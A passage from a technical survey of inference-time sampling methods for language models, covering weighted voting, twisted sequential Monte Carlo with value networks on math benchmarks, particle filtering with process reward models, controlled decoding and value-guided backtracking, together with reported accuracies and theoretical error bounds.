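Power weights did worse than equal weights in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. They still beat a single text in seven settings, which is consistent with Karan and Du's finding that sharpening improves single answers. The two exceptions were Nemotron in mathematics and physics. Cubed probabilities are so uneven that the most probable of the eight texts often decides the vote. If that text is right less often than a randomly chosen one, likelihood is a poor guide to correctness for Nemotron, and the problem is the target distribution itself.

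Eight base samples are far too few to represent a power distribution at α = 4, so the experiment does not measure the target's effect precisely, and some of the loss is ordinary importance-sampling error. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with eight independent Power-SMC runs on 1,118 multi-step reasoning questions, and the two agreed on 99.55% of them. But that vote used the final particles of a Power-SMC run, which had already gone through low-temperature proposals and resampling, so the agreement does not validate the reweighting of base samples in the main experiment.

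Their remedy, SoftSat, ranks the eight texts by probability and bases the weights on rank alone, so every problem gets the same set of weights. The weight rises with rank and levels off for roughly the top quarter, which limits the influence of any single text. With their settings, the most probable text counts only about one and a half times as much as the least probable. SoftSat is therefore close to an equal vote. Its scores are higher than those of an equal vote in five settings, the same in one and lower in three, with no difference above 1.5 points. Most of the recovery comes from removing the sharpening. It is not known whether a vote over fresh samples from the power distribution would show the same losses in these nine settings.

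## Mathematical reasoning: value-guided particles against reranking

A model's own probabilities proved unreliable for identifying the right answer. In mathematics, developers can train a separate network to score solutions, because they know the answers to the training problems. The simplest way to use these scores is to rerank complete solutions, with either best-of-n or weighted majority voting. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total, whereas plain majority voting doesn't need scores.

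Reranking is a strong alternative to particle methods on math problems because solutions with different reasoning can still agree on the final number, which is evidence that the number is right. To justify its extra complexity, a particle method has to gain something by intervening before the solutions are complete.

### A target made of correct solutions

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) targets the generator's own distribution, restricted to solutions with the right answer. This is a hard constraint, with φ(x) equal to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, but no program can check it at test time.

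The optimal twist for this target is the value V(s), the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from the partial solution s. Feng and colleagues use its square root instead:

ψ(s) = √V(s)

The difference comes from the proposal. V is the optimal twist if the sampler also uses it to choose what to write next. Feng and colleagues resample after whole reasoning steps, and summing over all possible steps is intractable, so they sample each step from the generator alone. They then choose the twist that minimizes the variance of the next weight. For the last step this is √V, and working backwards gives the same form for every earlier step. They call this twist locally optimal because it minimizes the variance one step at a time.

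Suppose two equally likely partial solutions have values of 0.81 and 0.01. With V as the twist, resampling makes 81 copies of the first for every copy of the second. If a copy of the second finishes correctly, it counts 81 times as much as a success from the first. Using √V as the twist instead reduces both ratios to 9. The relative second moment of the final weight is 2.44 with V, 1.49 with √V and 2.44 with no twist.

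When the sampler extends s by a step a, the weight is

wₜ = √( V(sa) / V(s) )

and for the last step it is V(x) / √V(s). The network's estimate V(x) for the finished solution stands in for the unknown φ(x).

### Training the value network

The value network starts from the same pretrained model as the generator, with an added linear output layer. Feng and colleagues train it with Zhao and colleagues' contrastive twist learning method. For each training problem, the generator produces 40 or 80 solutions, depending on the model, and Feng and colleagues check them against the known answer. They discard problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong.

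The correct solutions are exact samples from the target and serve as the positive samples. The negative samples are all the solutions for the problem, weighted by the network's current estimates. This avoids labeling individual steps, the main expense in training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model, which scores only complete solutions, can use the same data as the value network.

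One formula in the appendix looks wrong. It weights each negative sample by V(sa) / V(s), but the correct weight for solutions drawn independently from the generator is V(sa). If the code uses this formula, the network learns something other than the value.

### Resampling between steps

The generators separate their reasoning steps with a blank line, and the sampler resamples only at these breaks so that the network evaluates complete steps. Resampling at every token would also require synchronizing the particles far more often. Feng and colleagues don't resample during the first 50 tokens and allow at most five rounds of resampling per solution.

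One of their examples is to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. One partial solution divided 21 by six. The network gave it a value of 0.02, and the sampler dropped it. Another divided 21 by three to get the correct side length of 7 inches. The network gave this one a value of 0.36, and the sampler copied it.

When the solutions are complete, a vote weighted by their final weights chooses the answer. Because of memory limits, Feng and colleagues produced 240 solutions in batches of 40 and resampled only within each batch. Pooling the batches without bias also requires multiplying all the weights in a batch by the product of that batch's earlier average weights, which the published algorithm does not do.

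### Bias and variance in process reward models

Feng and colleagues point out that weighted majority voting is importance sampling, with the generator as the proposal and the judge's score as the weight. The ideal score is φ(x), so they ask whether each kind of judge would give this score if the network made no errors.

Some process reward models learn from automatic labels, which estimate the value after each step from simulated continuations. The usual ways to combine the step values into a score are the product and the minimum. A correct solution with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 after its three steps has a product of 0.4 and a minimum of 0.5, while φ is 1. Both scores are therefore biased even when every value is exact, and the product also favours solutions with fewer steps. The last value alone would be unbiased.

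Human labels record whether each step is correct. Feng and colleagues define a correct step as one that belongs to at least one correct solution. Under this definition, every step of a correct solution scores 1 and every wrong solution contains a 0, so the product and the minimum both equal φ. (The definition assumes that a faulty step always leads to a wrong answer, which real solutions don't always satisfy.) But such labels work poorly for resampling because, like token masks, they treat a nearly hopeless step the same as a safe one.

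Twisted SMC avoids both problems when the values are exact. Its weights multiply to φ(x), so they introduce no bias. Its intermediate values reflect how likely the generator is to succeed, which reduces the variance.

Their experiments mostly agree with this analysis. With value estimates, the last value gave the best results and the product the worst. With human step labels, the minimum was best overall, and the product was nearly as good. They also compared twists for resampling on MATH500, using the generator based on Llemma-7B, a mathematical language model. Human step labels brought no improvement. An automatically trained process reward model helped, but less than their own value network, probably because its values described a different generator. Using V as the twist gave worse results than using √V.

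### Results with 240 solutions

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B as generators, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Every method except the first used 240 solutions per problem.

| Method | GSM8K, Llemma | GSM8K, DeepSeek | MATH500, Llemma | MATH500, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 38.2 | 61.2 | 19.4 | 30.8 |
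| Majority vote | 72.5 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| Weighted vote, outcome reward model | 78.7 | 86.6 | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| Weighted vote, human step labels | 73.6 | 87.0 | 43.2 | 55.2 |
| Weighted vote, automatic step labels | 79.2 | 89.5 | 43.6 | 52.6 |
| Twisted SMC, majority vote | 78.1 | 89.5 | 44.2 | 55.6 |
| Twisted SMC, weighted vote | 80.4 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 60.8 |

Twisted SMC with a weighted vote has the highest accuracy in every column, 1.2 to 5.6 points above the best weighted vote over independent solutions. With 500 problems, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 2.2 points, so the smaller MATH500 lead is uncertain on its own. On another 500 MATH problems, held out for validation, the leads were 4.0 and 3.2 points. The comparison omits best-of-n because earlier work had found weighted voting to be better.

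The table does not show how much of the lead comes from resampling. Twisted SMC with a plain majority vote beats an ordinary majority vote by about three points on MATH500, but the ordinary vote uses no learned scorer. The missing control is a weighted vote over independent solutions scored by the same value network. With enough solutions in each batch, that vote and twisted SMC would choose the same answer, because both estimate the same total weight for each answer. If 240 solutions are enough on most problems, much of the lead may reflect a better scorer rather than better sampling. The closest available control is the outcome reward model, which was trained on the same data but with a different loss and a different selection of solutions.

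A cleaner comparison keeps the value network fixed and changes the selection rule. Blockwise best-of-n keeps only the partial solution with the highest value and copies it 40 times. Step-level beam search keeps the few with the highest values and copies each the same number of times. Both did worse than twisted SMC with the same network and batch size, although beam search still beat the voting baselines.

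On easy problems, twisted SMC has little room to improve on reranking. With DeepSeek on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, twisted SMC and a weighted vote with automatic step labels both scored 98.9%. With CodeLlama-7B and five solutions per problem on a quantitative inference task, twisted SMC scored 99.0% and a weighted vote with an outcome reward model scored 97.0%, a difference of four problems out of 200.

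### Particle filtering with a process reward model

An existing process reward model can also guide the particles directly, without a new value network. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) does this with particle filtering, another name for SMC in this setting. An earlier version of the paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), treats the reward model's score for each step as the probability that the step is accepted, and targets the generator's distribution conditioned on every step being accepted.

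The best results came from giving the reward model the whole partial solution as a single block and using its one score. The sampler resamples after every step with probabilities proportional to exp(score). Unlike twisted SMC, it does not divide by the previous score, so a good opening raises a solution's weight again at every later step. The distribution it implicitly targets therefore depends on all the intermediate scores and differs from the distribution of correct solutions even if the reward model is accurate.

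Puri and colleagues argue that sampling tolerates an imperfect reward model better than search does, because search looks for the highest-scoring solution and a single scoring error can create a false maximum. Xu, a co-author of the paper, gives a real example in the magazine article *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning*. The reward model scored the first step of a wrong solution at 0.95 and that of a correct one at 0.52. A search that keeps only the higher-scoring step discards the correct solution. Resampling in proportion to exp(score) still gives the correct first step 39% of the copies.

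That example also shows how weakly the published rule favors high-scoring particles. If scores lie between 0 and 1, one particle's expected number of copies in a round is at most 2.7 times another's, even if the reward model scores the other as certainly wrong.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with a budget of 64 generations for every method except the single answer. The reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B throughout. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) divides the budget among independent search trees, so one bad score can't ruin all of them.

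| Generator | One greedy answer | Best-of-n | Weighted best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering leads weighted best-of-n by 12 and 15 points with the general-purpose Llama models, but only by 2 to 3 points with the Qwen models, which specialize in mathematics. The table does not include plain majority voting. Puri and colleagues chose the reward model and the scoring method using 100 of the 500 test problems, which may slightly favour particle filtering.

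On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, particle filtering solved one or two more than DVTS with each generator. These differences are too small to rank the two methods. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper's earlier version reports seven solved problems, while Xu reports ten for particle filtering and seven for beam search.

Puri and colleagues also report that accuracy grows 4 to 16 times faster with the budget under particle filtering than under search. With Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, DVTS needed 32 generations to match particle filtering with eight. This comparison is fairer than the one with best-of-n because both methods use the reward model during generation.

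In a test on 100 problems, dividing a budget into independent groups of 16 particles worked better than using one large group, which suggests that resampling across the whole set reduces useful variety. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Puri's, report a related weakness in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. Process reward models often give overconfident scores early in a solution, and particle filtering then commits to a poor line of reasoning too soon. Random resampling therefore makes early pruning less likely but does not prevent it.

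### Revising duplicates with Metropolis–Hastings

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues address the loss of variety by rewriting low-reward duplicates. Their sampler uses 16 particles and, for mathematics, blocks of 512 tokens. A MATH500 answer of about 680 tokens, the length Karan and Du observed, spans only two blocks, so there is little opportunity to resample before the end.

The generator samples each block at low temperature, and a process reward model supplies the weights. After resampling, the sampler makes two attempts to replace the last block of each low-reward duplicate. It decides whether to accept each replacement by comparing two simulated continuations of the old version with two of the new.

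| Generator | Best-of-n | SMC with rewards only | With lookahead and revisions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |

These are MATH500 accuracies in percent. (The abstract gives 78.4 instead of 79.0 for Qwen2.5-7B.) Adding both lookahead and revisions to SMC with rewards only raises accuracy by 2.6 to 8.8 points. The ablation removes both at once, along with the extra tokens they require, so it does not show which of them helps.

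The best-of-n column is a weak baseline. It follows Ji and colleagues' work on power sampling, and in the one test where Markovic-Voronov and colleagues specify the ranking, best-of-n ranks solutions by the generator's own probability, while their sampler uses a reward model. A fair reranking baseline would score 16 or more complete solutions with that reward model, but the comparison doesn't include such a baseline.

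The final particles also don't follow a single well-defined target. The SMC stage targets a low-temperature model tilted by rewards, while the Metropolis–Hastings test uses the power distribution tilted by rewards. Such a test preserves its target only if it treats moves in both directions consistently. Here, high-reward copies are exempt from revision, so low-reward texts can become high-reward ones but the reverse is rare. This makes the procedure closer to search than to sampling, though it may be a sensible way to find a right answer.

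### What the equal budgets leave out

All three studies compare methods at equal budgets, but they define the budget differently and leave out some of the work.

| | Feng and colleagues | Puri and colleagues | Markovic-Voronov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is held equal | 240 solutions | 64 generations | 16 particles for the two SMC versions; tokens in one test on code |
| Calls to the judge | Outside the budget | Outside the budget | Outside the budget |
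| Training the judge | Outside the budget | Existing reward model | Existing reward models |
| Waiting between particles | Acknowledged, not measured | Outside the budget | Outside the budget |

Feng and colleagues' method calls its value network several times per solution, but the total computation is similar to scoring each finished solution with an outcome reward model. Both models process the same tokens, provided the value network keeps its cache. They also need about the same amount of training data, though majority voting requires neither model. The main hidden overhead is idle time, because reasoning steps differ in length and particles that finish a step early must wait for the slowest in each round. Feng and colleagues suggest using blocks of a fixed number of tokens to address this.

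Puri and colleagues state that, with prefix caching, particle filtering takes as much computation for generation as sampling N complete answers. This excludes the reward model, whose latency they acknowledge as a limitation. When the generator is the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the reward model is seven times its size, so reading a token takes roughly seven times the arithmetic of generating one. In best-of-n, the reward model reads each solution once. If it rereads the whole partial solution after each of ten equal steps in a particle filter, it processes 5.5 times as many tokens. Caching removes most of this repetition, but calls to the reward model still interrupt generation.

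Revisions make comparisons at equal particle counts even less informative. If each simulated continuation is one block long, each attempt generates five blocks, one new block and four continuations. Two attempts at revising a single duplicate therefore generate ten blocks, while ordinary generation of the next block for all 16 particles takes 16.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues do count tokens in an experiment on 82 HumanEval programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-n and reward-only SMC levelled off at about 73%, while the full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per task. Extra tokens alone therefore don't explain the full method's gain over reward-only SMC. But the reward for code comes from running unit tests, which best-of-n ignores in this experiment. If the same tests also grade the final program, a user could instead generate programs independently until one passes.

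### Closer sampling or better search

A user with a mathematics problem wants one right answer and doesn't need correct solutions in their proper proportions. Feng and colleagues concede that with a perfect value function, always continuing from the partial solution with the highest value would in theory give the best chance of success. Sampling is useful in their setting because the value estimates contain errors.

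Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence from their target distribution, but none of these three studies did. The best evidence that accurate sampling matters comes from comparing V with √V. Both have the same final target and rely on the same network, but the one with lower variance solved more problems. The advantage over beam search is harder to interpret because random resampling not only follows the target more closely but also keeps more varied solutions, which could help even a search with no particular target. Particle filtering's lead over DVTS is similarly ambiguous, but better search is the simpler explanation there because particle filtering's scoring rule does not target the distribution of correct solutions.

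### The case for reranking

Reranking scores complete solutions, so the score can be based on the final answer and the full argument instead of a prediction of how an unfinished argument will end. Voting also uses the number of other solutions that reached the same answer, which no partial solution contains. In Feng and colleagues' MATH500 experiments, majority voting alone raised accuracy from 19.4% to 41.2% for Llemma and from 30.8% to 52.8% for DeepSeek. Twisted SMC with a trained value network added a further 5.2 and 8.0 points, respectively.

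These votes are more informative because the solutions are independent. Particles copied from one partial solution inherit its mistakes, so they may all reach the same wrong answer. Independent solutions share a mistake only because the generator tends to make it. They can also be generated in parallel without synchronization, and a developer who later obtains a better scoring model can rescore the old solutions instead of generating new ones. Since reranking doesn't use intermediate value estimates, a bad estimate can't eliminate a good solution early.

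As with output constraints, resampling can help most where the generator rarely succeeds. If the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, 16 independent solutions include a correct one in 97% of cases. The remaining difficulty is recognizing it, and resampling does not improve the judge. If the generator succeeds only 1% of the time, even 64 solutions include a correct one in just 47% of cases. This fits Puri and colleagues' results, where resampling's lead over reranking was much larger for the Llama models than for the stronger Qwen models. Feng and colleagues recommend twisted SMC mainly for generators that have trouble producing correct solutions.

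## When the value function is wrong: guided decoding and backtracking

Reranking and particle methods both generate many texts per prompt. Adding a value function's predictions to the next-token scores and sampling one text, without weights, takes less compute. One text would be enough if the values were exact, but learned values contain errors, and a sampler without weights cannot correct them.

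### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a network called a prefix scorer. Its output V(s) estimates the mean reward of the finished text if the base model continues from the partial text s. They compared two training methods. CD-FUDGE fits V(s) to the final rewards of texts that the base model generated. CD-Q fits V(s) to the average of V(sa) over possible next tokens a, weighted by their probabilities under the base model, and to the reward once the text is complete. CD-Q can learn from text from any source, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training.

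The token-wise sampler draws

q(a | s) in proportion to p0(a | s) · exp(β · V(sa))

Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a token-level objective, which trades the expected gain in V at each step against the divergence from the base model's next-token distribution. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one used in reinforcement learning.

The block-wise sampler generates K candidate blocks of M tokens from the base model, keeps the block with the highest V, and continues from there. If one block covers the whole text, this becomes best-of-K.

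Mudgal and colleagues judged each method by its reward at a given KL divergence from the base model. This also indirectly tests how close each method comes to the target, because no sampler can achieve more reward at a given divergence than the tilted target with that divergence. This limit follows from the identity that links PPO's objective to KL(q ‖ σ). They cite theoretical work showing that best-of-K comes close to it.

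The first experiment used a small PaLM 2 model and rewarded long responses, since length is easy to measure without error. Block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. The divergences are upper bounds, equal to log K − (K − 1)/K per block. The bound is 0.96 nats for K = 6 and 2.93 for K = 50, so the totals nearly agree when CD-Q generates a response in three blocks.

The results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, where a larger language model compared the responses with the base model's. Token-wise guidance improved little on the fine-tuned baselines. Block-wise guidance improved substantially but fell short of best-of-K, as it also did on summaries. The prefix scorers are probably the weak point, since they identified the preferred response in a pair only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested,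 gave a better trade-off, which fits this explanation because the sampler then makes fewer decisions based on predicted rewards.

The scorers were less sensitive to a change of base model. They matched best-of-K on two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, although their values are based on how the original model would continue.

### The mean reward is the wrong value

Even with a perfect prefix scorer, the token-wise rule would not sample from the reward-tilted target. The optimal twist ψ⋆(s) is the mean of exp(βr) over completions, whereas the rule uses exp(β · mean of r). If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance and β = 5, the first is 74.7 and the second is 12.2. By Jensen's inequality, the second is never larger than the first. For small β, their logarithms differ by about β²/2 times the variance of the reward, so the rule undervalues prefixes with uncertain rewards.

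Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two openings. The first always leads to a reward of 0.6. After the second, one more token determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and the two outcomes are equally likely under the base model.

| | First opening | Second opening | Probability of drawing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(β · mean reward) | 20.1 | 12.2 | 38% |
| Mean of exp(β · reward) | 20.1 | 74.7 | 79% |

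After the second opening, both rules pick the good token 99.3% of the time. The mean reward doesn't account for this later guidance because it measures how well the base model would finish the text alone. The average reward is 0.75 with the mean-reward rule and 0.91 with the correct one.

Hard constraints are the extreme case. Validity as a reward is log φ, which is 0 for a valid text and minus infinity for an invalid one. The mean reward is minus infinity wherever the base model has any chance of failing, while the correct value is the probability of success.

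A developer can avoid the problem by training the network to predict exp(βr) directly. This training is harder when β is large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 20, the training targets range from 1 to almost 500 million, so a few high-reward texts dominate the squared error. The network also works only for the β used in training, whereas a mean-reward scorer lets the user change β at any time.

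Averages over the base model's completions can also mislead a search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to texts of 20 random bits. A text that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. A text that starts with 1 always earns 1/512. The average reward is 1/1,024 after a first bit of 0 and 1/512 after a 1, so a beam search that uses exact averages discards every text that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512, unless it keeps more than 512 candidates. Sampling texts in proportion to base probability times reward yields a text with a reward of 1 a third of the time.

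### Small errors in the right value

Now suppose the network does estimate ψ⋆, but inaccurately. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that its estimate ψ is within a fixed factor of the truth for every partial text:

1/(1 + ε) ≤ ψ(s) / ψ⋆(s) ≤ 1 + ε

In Rohatgi and colleagues' first example, the base model draws each letter of a text uniformly from a, b and c, and a text is valid if it contains no c. The value estimates are too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the last letter is a, and exact otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the guided sampler draws a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice over 100 letters. Over 10,000 letters, texts from the target distribution contain 5,000 a's on average, with a standard deviation of 50, while the sampler's texts contain about 5,238. They prove that the total variation distance from the target grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the text's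 length, until it reaches a constant.

Every estimate in this example is within 10% of the true value, and every text is valid. The errors accumulate because the sampler uses an inflated value each time it evaluates the letter "a". The next estimate doesn't include the previous letter's inflation, but the sampler has already drawn that letter.

In the second example, the estimates lag one token behind. The base model draws 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies a text's potential by e, so 1s make up 73% of tokens under the target. A lagging estimate gives both candidates the same value, so the sampler draws 1 only half the time. The next estimate reflects the choice, but by then the sampler can't change it. No estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two, but the divergence from the target grows by 0.12 nats per token.

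Errors do not accumulate if the estimates satisfy the recursion for the optimal twist, meaning that ψ(s) equals the average of ψ(sa) over next tokens a drawn from the base model. All the local normalizers then equal 1, and the sampler draws exactly from a target with a slightly wrong potential. The ratio of a fine-tuned model's probability for s to the base model's always satisfies this recursion, but the estimates of a separate network trained by regression generally do not. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier study found values derived from a pair of models more effective for token-level guidance.

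*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* analyses the size of these violations, called the Bellman error. If every step is wrong by 1% in the same direction, the errors multiply to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, compared with about 2.7 if every step is wrong by 0.1%. The paper proves that a Bellman error of order 1/T, for a text of T steps, is small enough to reduce the computation SMC needs from exponential to polynomial in T. It also proves that guiding a single text without correction can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the values are perfect.

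A Bellman error of order 1/T keeps ψ within a constant factor of ψ⋆, but ψ can be that close even when the Bellman error is larger. In the letter example, ψ is always within 10% of ψ⋆, yet it violates the recursion by about 5% at every step. These violations largely cancel over a text, so a method that tracks them can correct the sampler.

### A random walk that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). At each step, the sampler stays at the current partial text s with probability one half. Otherwise it either appends a token a, with probability proportional to p0(a | s) · ψ(sa), or erases the last token, with probability proportional to ψ(s). After a fixed number of steps, it returns the current text if it is complete and starts again if it isn't.

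This works because each move and its reverse have the same score once the scores for all moves from each text s are multiplied by p0(s), the base probability of reaching s. For appending a to s and erasing it from sa, that score is p0(sa) · ψ(sa). In the long run, the walk therefore makes each move as often as its reverse, and the time it spends at a text is proportional to the total scaled score of the moves from that text. The only move from a complete text x is to erase its last token, so the time spent at x is proportional to p0(x) · φ(x), provided the sampler uses the true potential φ for complete texts. Errors in ψ change how long the walk spends at partial texts, but the proportions of complete texts stay correct.

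When the walk moves, it erases a token with probability 1/(1 + w), where w is the average of ψ(sa) over next tokens a drawn from the base model, divided by ψ(s). This w is also the incremental weight of twisted SMC with its best proposal. If w is 0.1, the continuations look much worse on average than s did, and 91% of the walk's moves are backward.

In the two-token example, with model A as the base model and model B's probability as the potential, suppose an uninformative value function returns 0.25 after either first token. The exact values are 0.09 after a and 0.41 after b, so the walk steps back 74% of the time when it is at a and 38% of the time when it is at b. In the long run, 18% of its complete texts begin with a, which matches the target.

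With exact values, w is always 1, so the walk erases tokens as often as it adds them. The length of the text then follows an unbiased random walk, which takes about H² moves to first reach H tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens would take about a million moves, whereas a guided sampler with exact values would need only 1,000 draws.

The method generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989, which uses approximate counts of the solutions to a combinatorial problem to sample them nearly uniformly. When the base model is uniform, estimating ψ⋆ for a hard constraint amounts to counting valid completions.

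### What the guarantee requires

The main guarantee assumes that the potential of every complete text is known exactly and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Apart from logarithmic factors in H and ε, the walk then needs about

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps for its complete texts to come within a total variation distance of δ from the target. The value errors affect the running time but not the limit.

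After that many steps, the walk is at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). It may therefore need about H restarts, which makes the total time proportional to H³. Staying longer at complete texts reduces this to H². Each step also requires a value for every token in the vocabulary. Rejection sampling can avoid this, but the computation it needs grows with the largest factor by which the target raises a next token's probability.

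A second guarantee needs only average accuracy and does not require the exact final potential. It assumes that the averages of ψ/ψ⋆ and ψ⋆/ψ, over partial texts from the target, are at most 1 + ε. The number of steps grows with H⁵, and the result is weaker. Except for texts that together hold at most a fraction δ of the target's probability, the sampler produces each text with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 1/192,000. The bound prevents the sampler from underweighting the covered texts by a factor exponential in H, but it does not ensure that they appear in the correct proportions.

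Ordinary training does not guarantee even this average accuracy. Regression on the base model's texts controls the average error over those texts, so the error can still be large on openings that the target favours and the base model rarely produces. It also controls absolute rather than relative error. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the target contains a single text of H bits, and the value function returns zero throughout the first half of the text and is exact afterwards. For H = 40, its absolute error is never more than about one in a million, but a sampler would have to guess the first 20 bits correctly before it got any useful guidance.

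### Experiments with the walk

The version of VGB that Rohatgi and colleagues tested stops at the first complete text. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can bias the output. In the two-token example with the uninformative values, the first complete text begins with the token *a* in 30% of runs, compared with 50% for the uncorrected sampler and 18% under the target.

The main baseline was token-by-token guidance with the same learned values, so the experiments also provide recent evidence on unweighted guidance. In the a, b, c task, with texts of 5 to 10 letters, the walk had a lower KL divergence from the target than guidance did, especially for the longer texts. In another synthetic task, the network's value estimates for certain tokens were unreliable until the next token showed whether they were right. Guidance often chose the wrong token there, and the walk found a valid text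 faster.

A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also wrote test cases for a Python function. Over 20 runs of 1,000 valid test cases each, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for the walk and 92.2 for guidance, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The methods did not differ clearly in the types of objects in the test cases or in the number of distinct ones.

A further test, which required no training, had the same model write 32 tokens without the letter "e". Token masking is equivalent to value guidance that gives every valid partial text the same value. Rohatgi and colleagues multiplied this value by a constant α, between 0 and 1, for each remaining token. This doesn't affect masking, but it sets the walk's probability of erasing a token to α / (α + L(s)), where L(s) is the total base probability of the permitted next tokens. The walk is therefore likely to backtrack when most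 of the probability falls on words with an "e". Across a wide range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated the walk's texts as more coherent than the masked ones.

These texts are short, and the experiments do not include SMC. The experiments support backtracking over unweighted guidance, though backtracking usually takes more computation. They don't establish whether SMC particles would have been a better use of the same computation.

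### Erasing symbols after a bracket error

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of backtracking in an earlier paper, *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They trained a small transformer on strings of 32 round and square brackets that must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. Square brackets were rare in the training data. When given prefixes of 25 to 31 symbols with mostly square brackets, the model completed 94% of them correctly.

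They kept each failed string up to the symbol before the first error. They then let the model continue from these error-inducing prefixes, either directly or after erasing some symbols.

| Symbols erased | Share of valid strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

Erasing one symbol hardly helps, because the unusual opening that led to the error remains, while erasing eight removes more of that opening. But the model had generated at most seven symbols of each string, so erasing eight must also remove part of the prefix it was given. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an easier task.

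In that test the researchers forced the erasures. They also trained a single-layer verifier on fewer than 900 strings to detect errors. With up to four erasures of six symbols each, it raised accuracy on the same prefixes to 0.921. The model had already failed on these prefixes, so the gain on typical inputs is smaller. On 10,000 new prefixes, also with mostly square brackets, four erasures of four symbols each reduced errors from 240 to 179 with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, and from 462 to 200 without it.

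Botta and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama write test cases. With backtracking, 71.4% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling settings. The 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the difference is uncertain.

This method is designed to produce a valid text, not to match the target's proportions. It fills erased positions with the most likely tokens and stops backtracking after a set number of erasures. For the easier goal of finding one valid text, a verifier of partial texts can greatly reduce the number of draws. If only one string of 20 random bits is valid, finding it takes about 21 million bit draws on average when only complete strings are checked, but 40 when each bit is checked as it is drawn.

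### SMC with inaccurate values

VGB's guarantee raised the question of whether SMC has a similar one. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, a team that includes Rohatgi, derive one from two conditions. First, no single step may raise the true value by more than a factor c. Second, at every length, the intermediate target defined by ψ must be close to the true distribution of partial texts. They measure this by the χ² divergence, which is the relative variance of the weights that would turn one distribution into the other. If it is at most d at every length, one text selected from N particles has a total variation distance from the target of at most

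H · √( c · (d + 1) / N )

This explains why SMC works on the letter example. At every length, the intermediate target differs from the true distribution only in the last letter, so with ε = 0.1 the χ² divergence stays at about 0.002. Unlike unweighted guidance, SMC samples from these targets in the limit of many particles, because the next weight cancels the previous letter's inflation.

The second condition applies to average errors, so the bound can still hold when a few values are very inaccurate. SMC also runs its particles in parallel, so it takes about H rounds, while VGB needs at least on the order of H² sequential steps. But the bound requires a very large number of particles. With H = 100, c = 2 and d = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes four million particles, and halving the distance takes four times as many. SMC may perform much better in practice than in this worst case.

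Golowich and colleagues also identify limits of particle methods. If SMC draws its tokens from the base model, it can need on the order of √H particles even when the values are perfect, although a guided sampler would need only one text. Their variant avoids this by accepting or rejecting each extended text before it joins the particle set. Any particle method in their analysis that does not look ahead needs at least on the order of log H / log log H particles in the worst case, even if every value is within a constant factor of the true one.

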